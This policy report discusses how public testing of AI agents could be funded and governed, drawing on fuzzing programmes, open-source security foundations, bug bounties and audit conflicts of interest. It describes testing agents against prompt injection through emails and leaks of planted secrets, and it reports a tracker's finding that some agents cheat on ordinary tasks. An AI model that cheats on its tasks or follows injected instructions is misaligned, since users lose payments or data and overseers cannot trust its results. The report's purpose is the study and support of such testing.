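Microsoft started a hosted fuzzing service called Security Risk Detection in 2015 and discontinued it in June 2020, explaining that the industry was moving from audits by professional testers to automated testing by developers. That September it released a free replacement called OneFuzz, which users had to run on their own machines. Microsoft later gave up OneFuzz too. Its developers planned to archive it on September 30, 2023, and told users they could copy the code and make their own changes. Within a little over three years, customers who had relied on Microsoft to run their tests had to maintain the testing software themselves.

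GitHub, which Microsoft owns, closed the free code-scanning site LGTM.com in December 2022. It gave users four months' notice and helped many of them move to GitHub's own scanner (GitHub, 2022). Users lost the site's public quality badges and a console for searching code. Developers of the wiki software XWiki saw little alternative to GitHub's scanner, although they considered another product (forum thread, *Replace LGTM by CodeQL analysis on GitHub?*). Developers of the design program FreeCAD were still discussing how to set up scanning again after the site had closed (forum thread, *Shut down of LGTM.com*).

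These users were only inconvenienced, mainly because each company offered a replacement and they could test their own code however they liked. Users of a closed AI agent would have fewer options. If the only public testing programme shut down, the small business with the email agent could not continue testing just by downloading the tools. It would also need the scenarios, the saved attacks and a budget for model use.

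### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The US government instead paid for new bug-finding systems through a contest. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a health research agency. Teams had to build systems that could find and fix flaws in open-source software without human help. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* puts the total prize money at $30.5 million. Seven of the 42 teams won $2 million each in the semifinal (DARPA, 2024), and the top three finalists won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

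The final took place in August 2025. Organisers planted 63 flaws in real programs, using projects and test harnesses in the OSS-Fuzz format. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the seven systems ran for about 143 hours and that each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for AI models. AI companies donated the model credit. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and fixed 43. They also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18, Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, and Woeste reports 27 issues that outside engineers could reproduce, though some turned out to be harmless or already fixed.

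DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives an average cost of about $152 per task. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the teams spent $359,000 on computing and models, and the $152 is the cost per success. A success could be an input that proved a flaw existed, a patch, a verdict on an existing report, or a bundle linking these together. The seven teams worked on the same programs, so they found many of the same flaws. Dividing the $359,000 by the 54 planted flaws and DARPA's 18 real ones gives about $5,000 per distinct flaw, before prizes, salaries or development costs.

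Reliability mattered as much as clever techniques. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up, but built most of that lead after close competitors' systems had stopped working. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that applied only basic techniques, but did so reliably, would have ranked in the top three. This is a warning for anyone planning a permanent programme, which would have to run for years rather than six days.

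### Who has paid since the contest

All seven teams released their systems as open source, but more than six months later most people still couldn't use them. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the systems had been built around the contest's cloud service, which the organisers had shut down. Some teams had released versions or instructions for ordinary computers, but Team Atlanta had not, and its system needed more than 20 virtual machines.

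Chin and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the winning system, adapted three of its parts to run on a single machine. Each part took between one and about four days. They then tested eight projects for up to 24 hours each, with model use capped at $50 per run, and found ten new bugs. At one run per project, the models would have cost at most $400. The expensive research had already been done, and a little more work made it usable. The contest should have budgeted for that work from the start, for example by holding back part of each prize until outsiders could run the system.

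Several groups have since paid for the systems' use. DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who found and fixed flaws in important software. When the scheme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities and earned $830,000, or $10,000 per vulnerability, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Theori, which came third, now sells its system to businesses. Trail of Bits, which came second, has worked with the US health department on medical devices and has decided not to sell its tool.

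OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, has taken in two projects from the contest, including the one that Chin and colleagues built. Diecks (2026) says in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that the foundation will give the projects a neutral home and help check reports before they reach maintainers. Neither Diecks nor Woeste names anyone who has promised to pay for the computing and model use. The teams have kept finding flaws, but their work seems to depend on what each team can sell or get a grant for. The original prize pot would have paid for the large agent-testing programme for almost two years.

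### Finding a substitute for the crash

OSS-Fuzz works partly because a crash is an automatic sign of failure, so nobody has to judge whether the program's output is acceptable. A crash is also hard to fake, which matters more now that AI tools produce many plausible but mistaken bug reports. Google now requires stronger proof for its open-source bug bounty, such as reproducing the flaw in OSS-Fuzz, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026).

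An agent that pays a criminal's invoice doesn't crash. As far as its software is concerned, the payment went through normally.

Testers can detect an agent's failures by checking what it did in a simulated environment. A simulated bank can flag any payment to an account that isn't on the owner's approved list. To test for leaks, testers can put a made-up password in the inbox and search the agent's outgoing messages for it. Fuzzing uses similar checks. Many memory errors don't crash a program by themselves, so testers add sanitizers, which stop the program when such an error occurs.

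A check catches only what its designer thought of. One of the planted flaws in DARPA's final needed a different sanitizer from the usual one, and only one of the seven teams found it. Likewise, an agent could leak the made-up password with its letters reversed, and a simple search would miss it. Some rules, such as one against giving misleading advice, are also too vague for this kind of check, so a programme would still need AI judges for those, with people to hear appeals. It would make sense to spend most of the budget on testing payments, leaks, deletions and other actions that software can check, since these also cause much of the harm specific to agents.

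Even if automatic detection were perfect, people would still have to sort the reports and check the repairs. In Groß's six-month comparison, Fuzzilli produced 178 reports labelled as vulnerabilities, but removing duplicates and reports that led to no fix left only 37. Diecks describes a manual review of 630 AI-written patches that found 20% to 40% of them were wrong, even though they had passed every automatic check. Similarly, a developer could train an agent to ignore one malicious email but leave it open to a reworded version, so testers should retry each attack in several forms after a repair.

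The larger difficulty is cost. OSS-Fuzz was running 10 trillion test inputs a day in 2017, while the large agent-testing programme would make about 48 million attempts in a year. At 15 cents each, 10 trillion attempts on agents would cost $1.5 trillion. Testers therefore can't find weaknesses in agents by trying almost everything, and must pay for people or AI models that choose their attacks well.

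Even simple steps become expensive when an attack works only some of the time. To shorten a file that crashes a program, a fuzzer removes a piece and runs the program again, often in a fraction of a second. If a malicious email works only 10% of the time, the tester needs 29 attempts after each cut to be 95% sure of seeing it work at least once. Trying 100 possible cuts could take 2,900 attempts and cost $435. A programme would probably do this only for its most important attacks.

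### Closed products and rival sponsors

OSS-Fuzz also relies on open code. Google can test a library without asking for the maintainers' secrets, see which parts of the code the tests have reached, and let anyone check the results. OSS-Fuzz doesn't accept closed-source projects, which have to run their own copy of ClusterFuzz. Most leading agents are closed, so an outside tester can usually only send them messages and watch what they do.

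Testers could buy access as customers if the developer's terms allow it, or arrange it with the developer. They could publish a list of the tools, kinds of incoming material and rules they had tested, so the small business could see, for instance, that they had tried hidden instructions in the text of emails but not in attached spreadsheets. They could not measure how much of the model's code they had covered, but that figure would mean little for a neural network anyway.

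Google's 90-day disclosure deadline would suit agents fairly well, with one change. Some prompt injection weaknesses may take longer than 90 days to fix, so the programme could publish the agent's score on a fixed date and keep the attack private for longer. The developer would have time to fix the weakness but could not delay the score indefinitely.

Google's position as sponsor is probably the hardest part of the arrangement to copy. Google mostly tests software that it uses or might use, and few of the projects compete with it. Some do, such as the office software LibreOffice, in which OSS-Fuzz had found 33 vulnerabilities by May 2017. But if Google paid for public testing of agents, it would be paying to rank Gemini against its main rivals' products. A good result for Gemini would look suspicious, and Google would have little reason to pay to find flaws that its competitors could then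 fix.

A closer equivalent to Google's role would be a large company that uses many agents and sells none, such as a bank. It would gain from safer agents whoever made them and would have no product in the ranking. But a bank would care most about payments and customer data, and it could lose interest or cut its budget, as Microsoft did. If several such companies paid into a pooled fund, the testing would cover more kinds of agent and could continue if one of them left.

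## How do open-source security foundations raise and spend money?

Open-source software has had pooled funds of this kind since 2014. Companies pay into a nonprofit, which passes the money to projects whose code they all use. The companies have kept paying for over a decade, though much less than the most ambitious plan called for. By 2026, the shortage of people to deal with the flaws that AI tools were finding was more serious than the shortage of money.

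### From Heartbleed to a $150 million plan

In April 2014, researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from the memory of web servers. Much of the web relied on OpenSSL, but the project had been getting only about $2,000 a year in donations. Within weeks, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects, set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative. About a dozen companies, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook, each pledged it at least $100,000 a year for three years, or nearly $4 million in total.

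The initiative paid for full-time developers and a security audit at OpenSSL, and supported other neglected projects, such as software that synchronizes computers' clocks. But the pledges were a response to one emergency and covered only three years, while the software needed indefinite maintenance. In 2020 the Linux Foundation launched a broader body, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which took over the initiative's remaining work.

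OpenSSF announced $10 million in commitments from its members in October 2021. Two months later, Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging library that a huge number of companies used, became public, and the White House called a meeting with the industry about open-source security. In May 2022, OpenSSF and the Linux Foundation published a ten-part plan that would cost about $150 million over two years. It included training for programmers and outside reviews of up to 200 important components a year. Six companies pledged just over $30 million at the launch.

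Published grants since then have been far smaller than the plan called for. Alpha-Omega, an OpenSSF project that makes most of the large grants, had issued nearly $8.6 million by the end of 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). The exact shortfall is hard to measure because that figure excludes work by the companies' own engineers, which may have counted towards their pledges. But a shortfall was likely because the plan was essentially a list of work worth funding, and companies could benefit from that work without paying for it.

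### Dues and grants

OpenSSF is mainly a membership organisation. Members pay yearly dues in return for a say in its work, and the dues support staff, events, training and shared standards. OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 117 member organisations and a governing board of 20 people, 18 of whom work for companies. Three of the 20 represent the general members, one represents the associate members, such as nonprofits, and one represents individual security specialists. The other 15 come from companies such as Apple, Google, Huawei and JPMorgan Chase. Microsoft and IBM each have a second seat through a subsidiary.

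Alpha-Omega is part of OpenSSF but has its own donors, who give money for a specific purpose. It started in February 2022 with $5 million from Google and Microsoft, according to Alpha-Omega's *Reports*, and Amazon Web Services joined later. Alpha-Omega (2024) calls it a "Directed Fund" and says having few donors makes decisions efficient. In 2024 its leadership team had one person from each of the three companies and a co-founder who used to work at Google. Every significant decision had been unanimous, so no grant had gone ahead over a donor's objection.

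Alpha-Omega, a grant fund, spends far more on projects than OpenSSF's technical council does. In 2025 the council awarded $663,248 to 14 initiatives, up from $100,000 for five the year before. Alpha-Omega put $5.8 million into 14 projects, according to OpenSSF (2026). The average award was about $47,000 from the council and $414,000 from Alpha-Omega.

Dues are probably a steadier source of income than donations for a chosen purpose, because 117 members are unlikely to leave at once. A company may pay more if it can choose how its money is used, but then the fund has to keep persuading a few large donors to renew. One of Alpha-Omega's goals for 2025 was to raise at least $5 million in renewed funding, roughly as much as it spent that year.

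### What Alpha-Omega bought

In 2024 Alpha-Omega supported work at 15 organisations with 20 grants worth $4.5 million.

| Purpose | Amount | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Security staff | $2,860,000 | A full-time security engineer for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers |
| Software repositories | $662,400 | Proof of origin for programs in Homebrew, a catalogue of free software |
| Audits and repairs | $626,500 | An audit of FreeBSD, a free operating system |
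| Experiments | $400,000 | Protection against malicious web scripts in Jenkins, a tool for building software |

Almost two-thirds of the grant money went to salaries. This is encouraging for a testing programme, which would also need to pay staff. Before the grants, the Rust programming language had three part-time security volunteers, who could only react to problems. Its foundation has since hired two full-time engineers. At Node.js, security releases doubled.

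The FreeBSD audit, part of a $137,500 grant, found flaws that could let an attacker break out of a virtual machine (a simulated computer) into the real computer that runs it. FreeBSD's security team then worked on the fixes. Such an audit is a one-off purchase, but Alpha-Omega found that many of its longer relationships started with one.

Salaries are harder to hand over to another funder. Alpha-Omega aimed for a third of the organisations it supports to have another source of security funding by the end of 2025, but admitted that it would take them a long time to fund their own staff. Alpha-Omega has continued partly because its donors keep renewing their grants.

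Alpha-Omega had less success when it tried to help thousands of projects at once. It aimed to rid the 10,000 most important open-source projects of critical flaws. In 2024 it paid for scans of more than 9,000, which led to just over 70 reports of vulnerabilities and other bugs. But it failed to spread better security practices widely, because many maintainers of smaller projects were already working nights and weekends and didn't want more to do. The staff concluded that "adding money isn't a quick fix".

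More than 91% of donations to Alpha-Omega reached grant recipients. Alpha-Omega can keep its costs low because the recipients employ the people who do the work. A testing programme would employ many of its workers directly, so donors should not expect it to pass on the same share in grants.

### The $12.5 million of March 2026

On March 17, 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF would manage the money. These seven funders belong to five corporate groups, since Microsoft owns GitHub and Google DeepMind is part of Google. AWS said it contributed $2.5 million, a fifth of the total. Alpha-Omega had by then made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million in its four years, so the new money was a large increase.

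The donors said they gave the money because AI tools were finding flaws faster than maintainers could deal with them. AWS cited Anthropic's announcement that Claude Opus 4.6 had found and validated more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source projects in a first round of research. Maintainers were also getting many worthless AI-written reports. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2026), in *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era*, said the money would help turn findings into fixes that people install.

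Several of the donors sell the models that make flaws easy to find, so their donations partly pay towards a burden they help create. The donors also gain a market for their products. AWS's announcement describes its own AI coding and security products at some length, and much of what the companies offer maintainers is access to AI tools. These tools can save maintainers time, but a person still has to take responsibility for a change to software that millions of people use. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains part of the Linux kernel, said in the Linux Foundation's announcement that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem".

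Anthropic soon gave more. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* lists donations of $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, plus up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models across the whole project. The credits were worth up to 25 times the cash donations. Later in 2026, Anthropic launched a $35 million open-source fund, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*.

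Alpha-Omega has spent part of its money on people who help with security reports, whom it calls AI Security Engineers in Residence. In October 2026 it announced that one such grant had helped Drupal, a system for running websites, handle 256 AI-assisted security advisories in five months.

### Why paying for each finding stopped working

A bug bounty pays outsiders for each real flaw they report. It can attract far more people than a project could employ, and the project doesn't pay for failed searches. But somebody has to read every report, including the false ones.

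Suppose a project pays *B* dollars for a real flaw, and a report costs *c* dollars to prepare and has a probability *p* of being right. Someone who cares only about the money will send the report if

p × B > c

With a bounty of $1,000, the cost of preparing a report makes a large difference.

| Cost of preparing a report | Lowest probability worth trying | Reports per real flaw at that probability |
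|---|---|---|
| $500 | 50% | 2 |
| $50 | 5% | 20 |
| $5 | 0.5% | 200 |

If each report takes an hour to check, the maintainers in the last row spend 200 hours checking reports for each real flaw they find. The reporters do none of that work. Many reporters are more careful, but a few careless ones with AI tools can fill a small project's inbox.

This happened to curl, a free program for transferring data that is built into billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, tried making people who reported bugs declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it, according to the news site LWN. He then banned offenders, but they could open new accounts, and he shamed them in public, which helped a little. The project ended its bug bounty at the end of January 2026.

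Reports became less frequent at first, but curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, to GitHub. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, thought it was too early to tell whether the drop would last. According to *curl security moves again* (2026), the move proved to be a mistake, and curl returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards.

The flood of reports then returned. According to *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* (2026), reports in 2026 were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate, but their quality was now decent. More than 20 other projects told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend. About 15% to 16% of curl's reports were real vulnerabilities, and the project could publish nearly 50 vulnerabilities that year, according to a summary in daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*. Those figures imply more than 300 reports a year,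 or almost one a day.

Ending the bounty therefore removed one reason to send bad reports, but it couldn't reduce the work that good ones create. If reporters paid a refundable deposit and lost $50 for each false report, the lowest chance of success worth trying in the last row of the table would rise from 0.5% to about 5%. That would discourage careless reporters, and probably some honest beginners, but it wouldn't reduce the work of handling true reports. These take longer than false ones because the maintainers also have to write a fix, check it and warn users. Stenberg noted that very few reporters help with any of this.

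By summer curl's maintainers were exhausted, and the project accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Since late October it has asked people to report minor flaws in public, where anyone can help with them. Attackers can see those flaws before most users have the fix, so the project is accepting some risk to save its maintainers' time. It can't ignore AI-assisted reports, because one in September revealed one of the worst flaws in curl for a long time.

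The Internet Bug Bounty was better designed but still paused payouts. HackerOne runs this pooled fund, which software companies finance to reward people who find flaws in many open-source projects. It has awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. It paid only after a project had confirmed, fixed and published a flaw, with 80% of the award going to the finder and 20% to the project.

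These rules stopped the fund from paying for false reports, but researchers sent their reports to the project first, so maintainers still had to read the false ones. On a $1,000 award, the project received $200. At curl's confirmation rate, maintainers would have read six or seven reports for each award. If each report took an hour, the $200 would have paid them about $30 an hour for reading and left nothing for the repair.

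HackerOne stopped taking new submissions to the fund on March 27, saying that the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had shifted (HackerOne, 2026). The fund was still closed in May, when a HackerOne spokesperson said its award levels moved automatically with sponsors' contributions, according to Blizine (2026). So even before the pause, researchers could not be sure how much they would be paid for finding a flaw.

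Node.js explained that the pause also ended its bounty, because it had no budget of its own to replace the money. It still accepts reports, and Alpha-Omega has paid for engineers who can act on them. A project that has to choose between paying bounties and paying engineers is probably better off keeping the engineers, since AI has made flaws much easier to find and many people now report them for free.

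### Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency

The German government pays for open-source maintenance through the Sovereign Tech Agency, which it created in 2022 as the Sovereign Tech Fund. The agency's budget is roughly €10 million to €20 million a year, more than Alpha-Omega gave out in 2025 but well below the yearly cost of the $150 million plan.

The agency looks for software that many other programs depend on, serves the public interest and lacks enough support. Projects can apply, and its staff assess them. The agency usually commissions specific work under a contract, whereas Alpha-Omega uses lighter agreements. Alpha-Omega now runs four application rounds a year, helps suitable applicants write their plans, and asks for public monthly reports instead of holding them to rigid milestones.

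The German agency and Alpha-Omega have both paid for work on FreeBSD. The agency commissioned €686,400 of improvements between August 2024 and December 2025, according to the FreeBSD Foundation (2025). These included better security controls, automated testing and records of the components in each release. Alpha-Omega's $137,500 grant in 2024 paid for audits of the project's code and procedures. Companies may be slower to fund the kind of work the agency commissioned because it doesn't produce a list of flaws they can point to.

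A government agency doesn't have to please software companies, but it does depend on a yearly budget. Germany's coalition collapsed in November 2024, and parliament didn't pass the 2025 budget until September 2025. In the meantime, ministries could honour existing commitments but had little freedom to start new work. The FreeBSD contract ran throughout this period, which suggests a multi-year contract can protect a project from a political crisis, though a project still waiting for a contract would have been much less secure.

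The agency also aims to make Germany and Europe less dependent on technology they don't control. That aim suits open-source maintenance well, because anyone can use the improved code. In a public ranking of AI agents, most of the leading products would be American or Chinese, and their developers might suspect a European government of favouring local companies. The agency could answer that suspicion more easily if it paid for the tests but didn't choose the agents or the scoring rules.

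### Could such a foundation run agent testing?

Alpha-Omega's 2025 grants would have paid for the small testing programme three times over, or for about a third of the large one. The March 2026 donations suggest that the same companies could pay for the rest of the large one. A foundation could also hire staff, receive money from rival firms and pass it on with little overhead.

Donors to open-source security would not have the same shared interest in agent testing. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all use the Linux kernel, so all three gain when Alpha-Omega pays someone to repair it, and none loses a sale when the flaw becomes public. In agent testing, they would be paying for attacks on their own products, and each would have the same conflict of interest that Google would have as sole sponsor.

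Alpha-Omega's way of making decisions would work badly for a testing fund. If five developers funded it equally and acted only when all of them agreed, each could keep its own agent from being tested or delay an embarrassing result. A developer might not even need to object openly, because the others would know that it could withdraw a fifth of the budget.

Developers accept some of this when they sponsor contests, but if they dislike the terms of one contest, they can skip the next. A standing programme would have to keep publishing bad results about a company while asking it for next year's money.

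One possible safeguard is to put another organisation between the donor and the tester. In October 2026 Alpha-Omega announced the results of an audit of vLLM, free software for running AI models. Alpha-Omega paid for the audit, the security firm X41 D-Sec carried it out, and the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF) worked with the auditors. OSTIF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the organisation as a small nonprofit that has spent ten years improving the security of important open-source projects. A similar organisation could choose the testers for AI agents, so that testers didn't negotiate with the companies whose agents they were testing.

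This would reduce the pressure on individual testers, but it doesn't settle who chooses the targets and decides what to publish. The vLLM maintainers were also willing to be audited. Open-source maintainers generally welcome a free audit, while the developer of a closed agent can refuse access or challenge the method.

A better board would include more companies that use agents and fewer that sell them. Open-source foundations already attract such companies. JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Capital One have seats on OpenSSF's board, and the bank Citi backs Alpha-Omega. Agent developers could still contribute money without a vote on targets, scoring or publication.

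OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega could more easily take on the parts of the job where their donors' interests align. They could maintain free test environments, such as the simulated inbox and bank, and pay for repairs to open-source software that many agents share. A flaw in a common email connector, for example, would affect all the companies that used it.

Foundations could also pay for triage. About 13% of attempts submitted to the 2026 indirect injection contest passed judging, close to curl's confirmation rate. Automated judging would handle most reports, but people would still need to check some. If the number of reports needing human review doubled, as curl's reports did, the large programme would spend another $1 million a year, or about 6% of its budget.

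That extra money would pay for checking the reports, but not for fixing the weaknesses they describe. For a closed agent, only the developer's engineers can change the model or its filters, and they could fall behind just as curl's maintainers did. The programme should therefore group attacks that exploit the same weakness and send the developer one report with several examples, instead of hundreds of separate ones. It could also pay testers more for a new kind of attack than for another version of a known one, since a bounty on every success would reward people for submitting more variations of the same attack.

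## Does it matter who pays the tester?

AI developers can best afford to pay for testing, and they also have the most to lose from a bad result. Other industries have dealt with this conflict for decades, and economists who measured some of the damage found that testers can mislead badly when the company being tested hires and pays them. It is less clear how much of the problem comes from the payment itself.

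### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to get an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits in each of three seasons, measures the pollution in the factory's air and wastewater, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Normally, the factory chooses and pays the auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants with the regulator's help. About half of the plants carried on as before. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

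1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

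Under the old system, plants reported paying about $480 for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around $800. For $480, some auditors were probably skipping measurements. Many auditors reported pollution readings just inside the legal limit, including those for dust and soot from boiler chimneys.

| Readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Rechecks |
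|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants in the new scheme | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that the plant was within the limit. The new scheme cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting better auditors.

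Plants in the scheme also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few extremely high readings in the comparison group account for part of the gap, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues capped those readings.

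The experiment can't show how much of this was due to the central pool, because every treated plant got all the changes together. There were too few plants to test each change separately, and the researchers doubted that some would work alone. For example, if a central pool pays but the plant still chooses its auditor, auditors have a reason to be lenient so that they get picked.

Two findings suggest that payment was only part of the explanation. When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at plants in the scheme, but not at other plants. Auditors who had recently had a reading rechecked also became more accurate, even at plants that hired and paid them directly. Neither comparison was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

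Gujarat's existing rules for auditors looked strict but did little good while plants could shop for a lenient auditor and the regulator hardly looked at the reports. Under these rules, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for filing false reports.

### Bond ratings before and after 1974

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay the main agencies for this. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. Between those changes, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P.

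*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P switched to charging issuers, Moody's gave the same bond a higher rating on average. After the switch, S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, and the difference disappeared. The rise saved a typical issuer $51,000 a year in interest, or more than $222,000 in 2010 money.

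This study comes closer than the Gujarat experiment to isolating the effect of payment. S&P chose when to switch, so something else at the agency could have changed around the same time. But its ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if the fees were responsible. The study doesn't establish that the new ratings were less accurate, because S&P may have been too strict before.

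The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends charging issuers for ratings, noting that even among the mortgage investments at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, those with lower ratings defaulted more often over the next ten years. This shows that the ratings ranked the investments roughly correctly, but they could still have made all of them look too safe. If a test of AI agents had the same flaw, the small business could correctly pick the safer of two email agents, then wrongly conclude that it was safe enough to pay invoices without supervision.

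Other payers have their own interests. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want those yields but must hold extra capital against bonds with poor ratings, so a generous rating helps them too. A bank that already uses an agent might similarly want a good score to show its regulator. Charging deployers instead of developers would therefore change the conflict of interest without removing it.

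### The companies that left MITRE's tests

MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the CVE catalogue, also tests software that detects intruders on companies' computers. Its staff imitate the methods of known criminals or spies and publish what each product detected. MITRE doesn't rank the products, but their vendors turn the results into scores and advertise those. Participation is voluntary and requires a lot of staff time. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, says many participants are "repeat customers".

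In 2025 Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks stayed out of MITRE's stress test, saying they wanted to concentrate on their products. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) reports 30 participants in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025.

Clancy told Infosecurity Magazine (*Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test*, 2025) that MITRE makes the test harder every year and may have gone too far. MITRE had also stopped holding a yearly forum where vendors helped set the test's objectives, and Clancy planned to revive it for 2026. Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, argued that the exercise had become "vendor theater" and that companies were spending heavily on publicity instead of better security.

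Both explanations are plausible. MITRE announces in advance which attackers it will imitate, and vendors can adjust their products during the test. According to Techzine, some vendors in 2024 chose settings that suited the scoring but would have overwhelmed a real security team with false alarms. The companies that left also had little to gain by staying. Palo Alto Networks had detected every technique in the previous two rounds, so its next result could only be the same or worse.

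The departures also made the overall results look better. In 2024, about two-thirds of participants detected less than half of what they should have. In 2025, after the weaker vendors had left, the average was close to 100%. Suppose three products score 95% and six score 40%, for an average of 58%. If the six drop out, the average rises to 95% even though no product has improved.

MITRE is a nonprofit with no competing product, and it publishes its results, but vendors can still put pressure on it by withdrawing from its tests. A tester that relies on volunteers has a reason to keep its tests tolerable for them, whoever funds it. A public testing programme would have the same problem if developers could withdraw their agents, and the agents most in need of testing might be withdrawn first.

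### Where AI evaluators get their money

Many AI evaluators get some support from the companies they evaluate or from those companies' staff.

| Evaluator | Support from developers and their staff |
|---|---|
| METR | Free credits for using models, but no payment for assessments |
| Transluce | No company money in 2025, but 38% of revenue from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Gray Swan | Sponsored prizes and paid services |
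| Accenture's team at Anthropic | Direct payment from Anthropic |

METR doesn't take cash from developers, so they can't threaten to withhold a fee. But free credits can also create dependence, since model use is the biggest cost in the large programme. It would be safer for developers to commit the credits for several years, on the same terms for every company, before anyone knows the results.

The nonprofit evaluator Transluce reports in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 6% of its 2025 revenue came from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings. Transluce may accept payment for evaluations if it discloses the payment, but had done no paid evaluations by November 2026. It refuses money that would give a funder control over its findings, owns no shares in AI developers, and bars staff from evaluating a developer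 in which they or their spouse have a significant financial interest.

These rules are good, but they don't limit how much of the budget can come from developers' employees. The published share also counts only donations from people who worked for a developer at the time. A donation in February from someone who left Anthropic in January with a large shareholding would not count, although their wealth would still depend on the company.

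Gray Swan's tracker has published bad results for companies that support it. On its test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. This is mildly reassuring, but a bad score for one sponsor helps its rivals. It would be more reassuring if an outside group had repeated the tests and got scores similar to Gray Swan's for both sponsors and non-sponsors, but this is hard to do while the test items are private.

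The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations, has tried to set common rules in a standard called AEF-1. The standard requires an evaluator to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. It requires disclosure of potential conflicts and bars the developer from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator.

### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

The largest new commitment to outside testing also creates one of the clearest conflicts of interest. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced in September that evaluators from the consulting company Accenture would work inside Anthropic, with access comparable to an employee's. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work, which includes attacking models and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years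 in capacity for this kind of evaluation. That averages at least $200 million a year per company, about 12 times the budget of the large public programme.

Unlike a public contest, an evaluator working inside the company can watch a model develop during training, talk to the people building it, and check whether the company is keeping its safety promises.

Anthropic chose its independent evaluator and will pay it directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged there was no settled system for funding such evaluation. The company said that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither source existed yet. There were also no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report their findings.

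Accenture also has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success. It is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the two companies sell a joint service that helps businesses adopt AI for software development. A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. TechInformed reported that Accenture had announced a similar alliance with OpenAI eight days before the one with Anthropic. The OpenAI alliance makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic but gives it more reason to want customers to trust AI in general.

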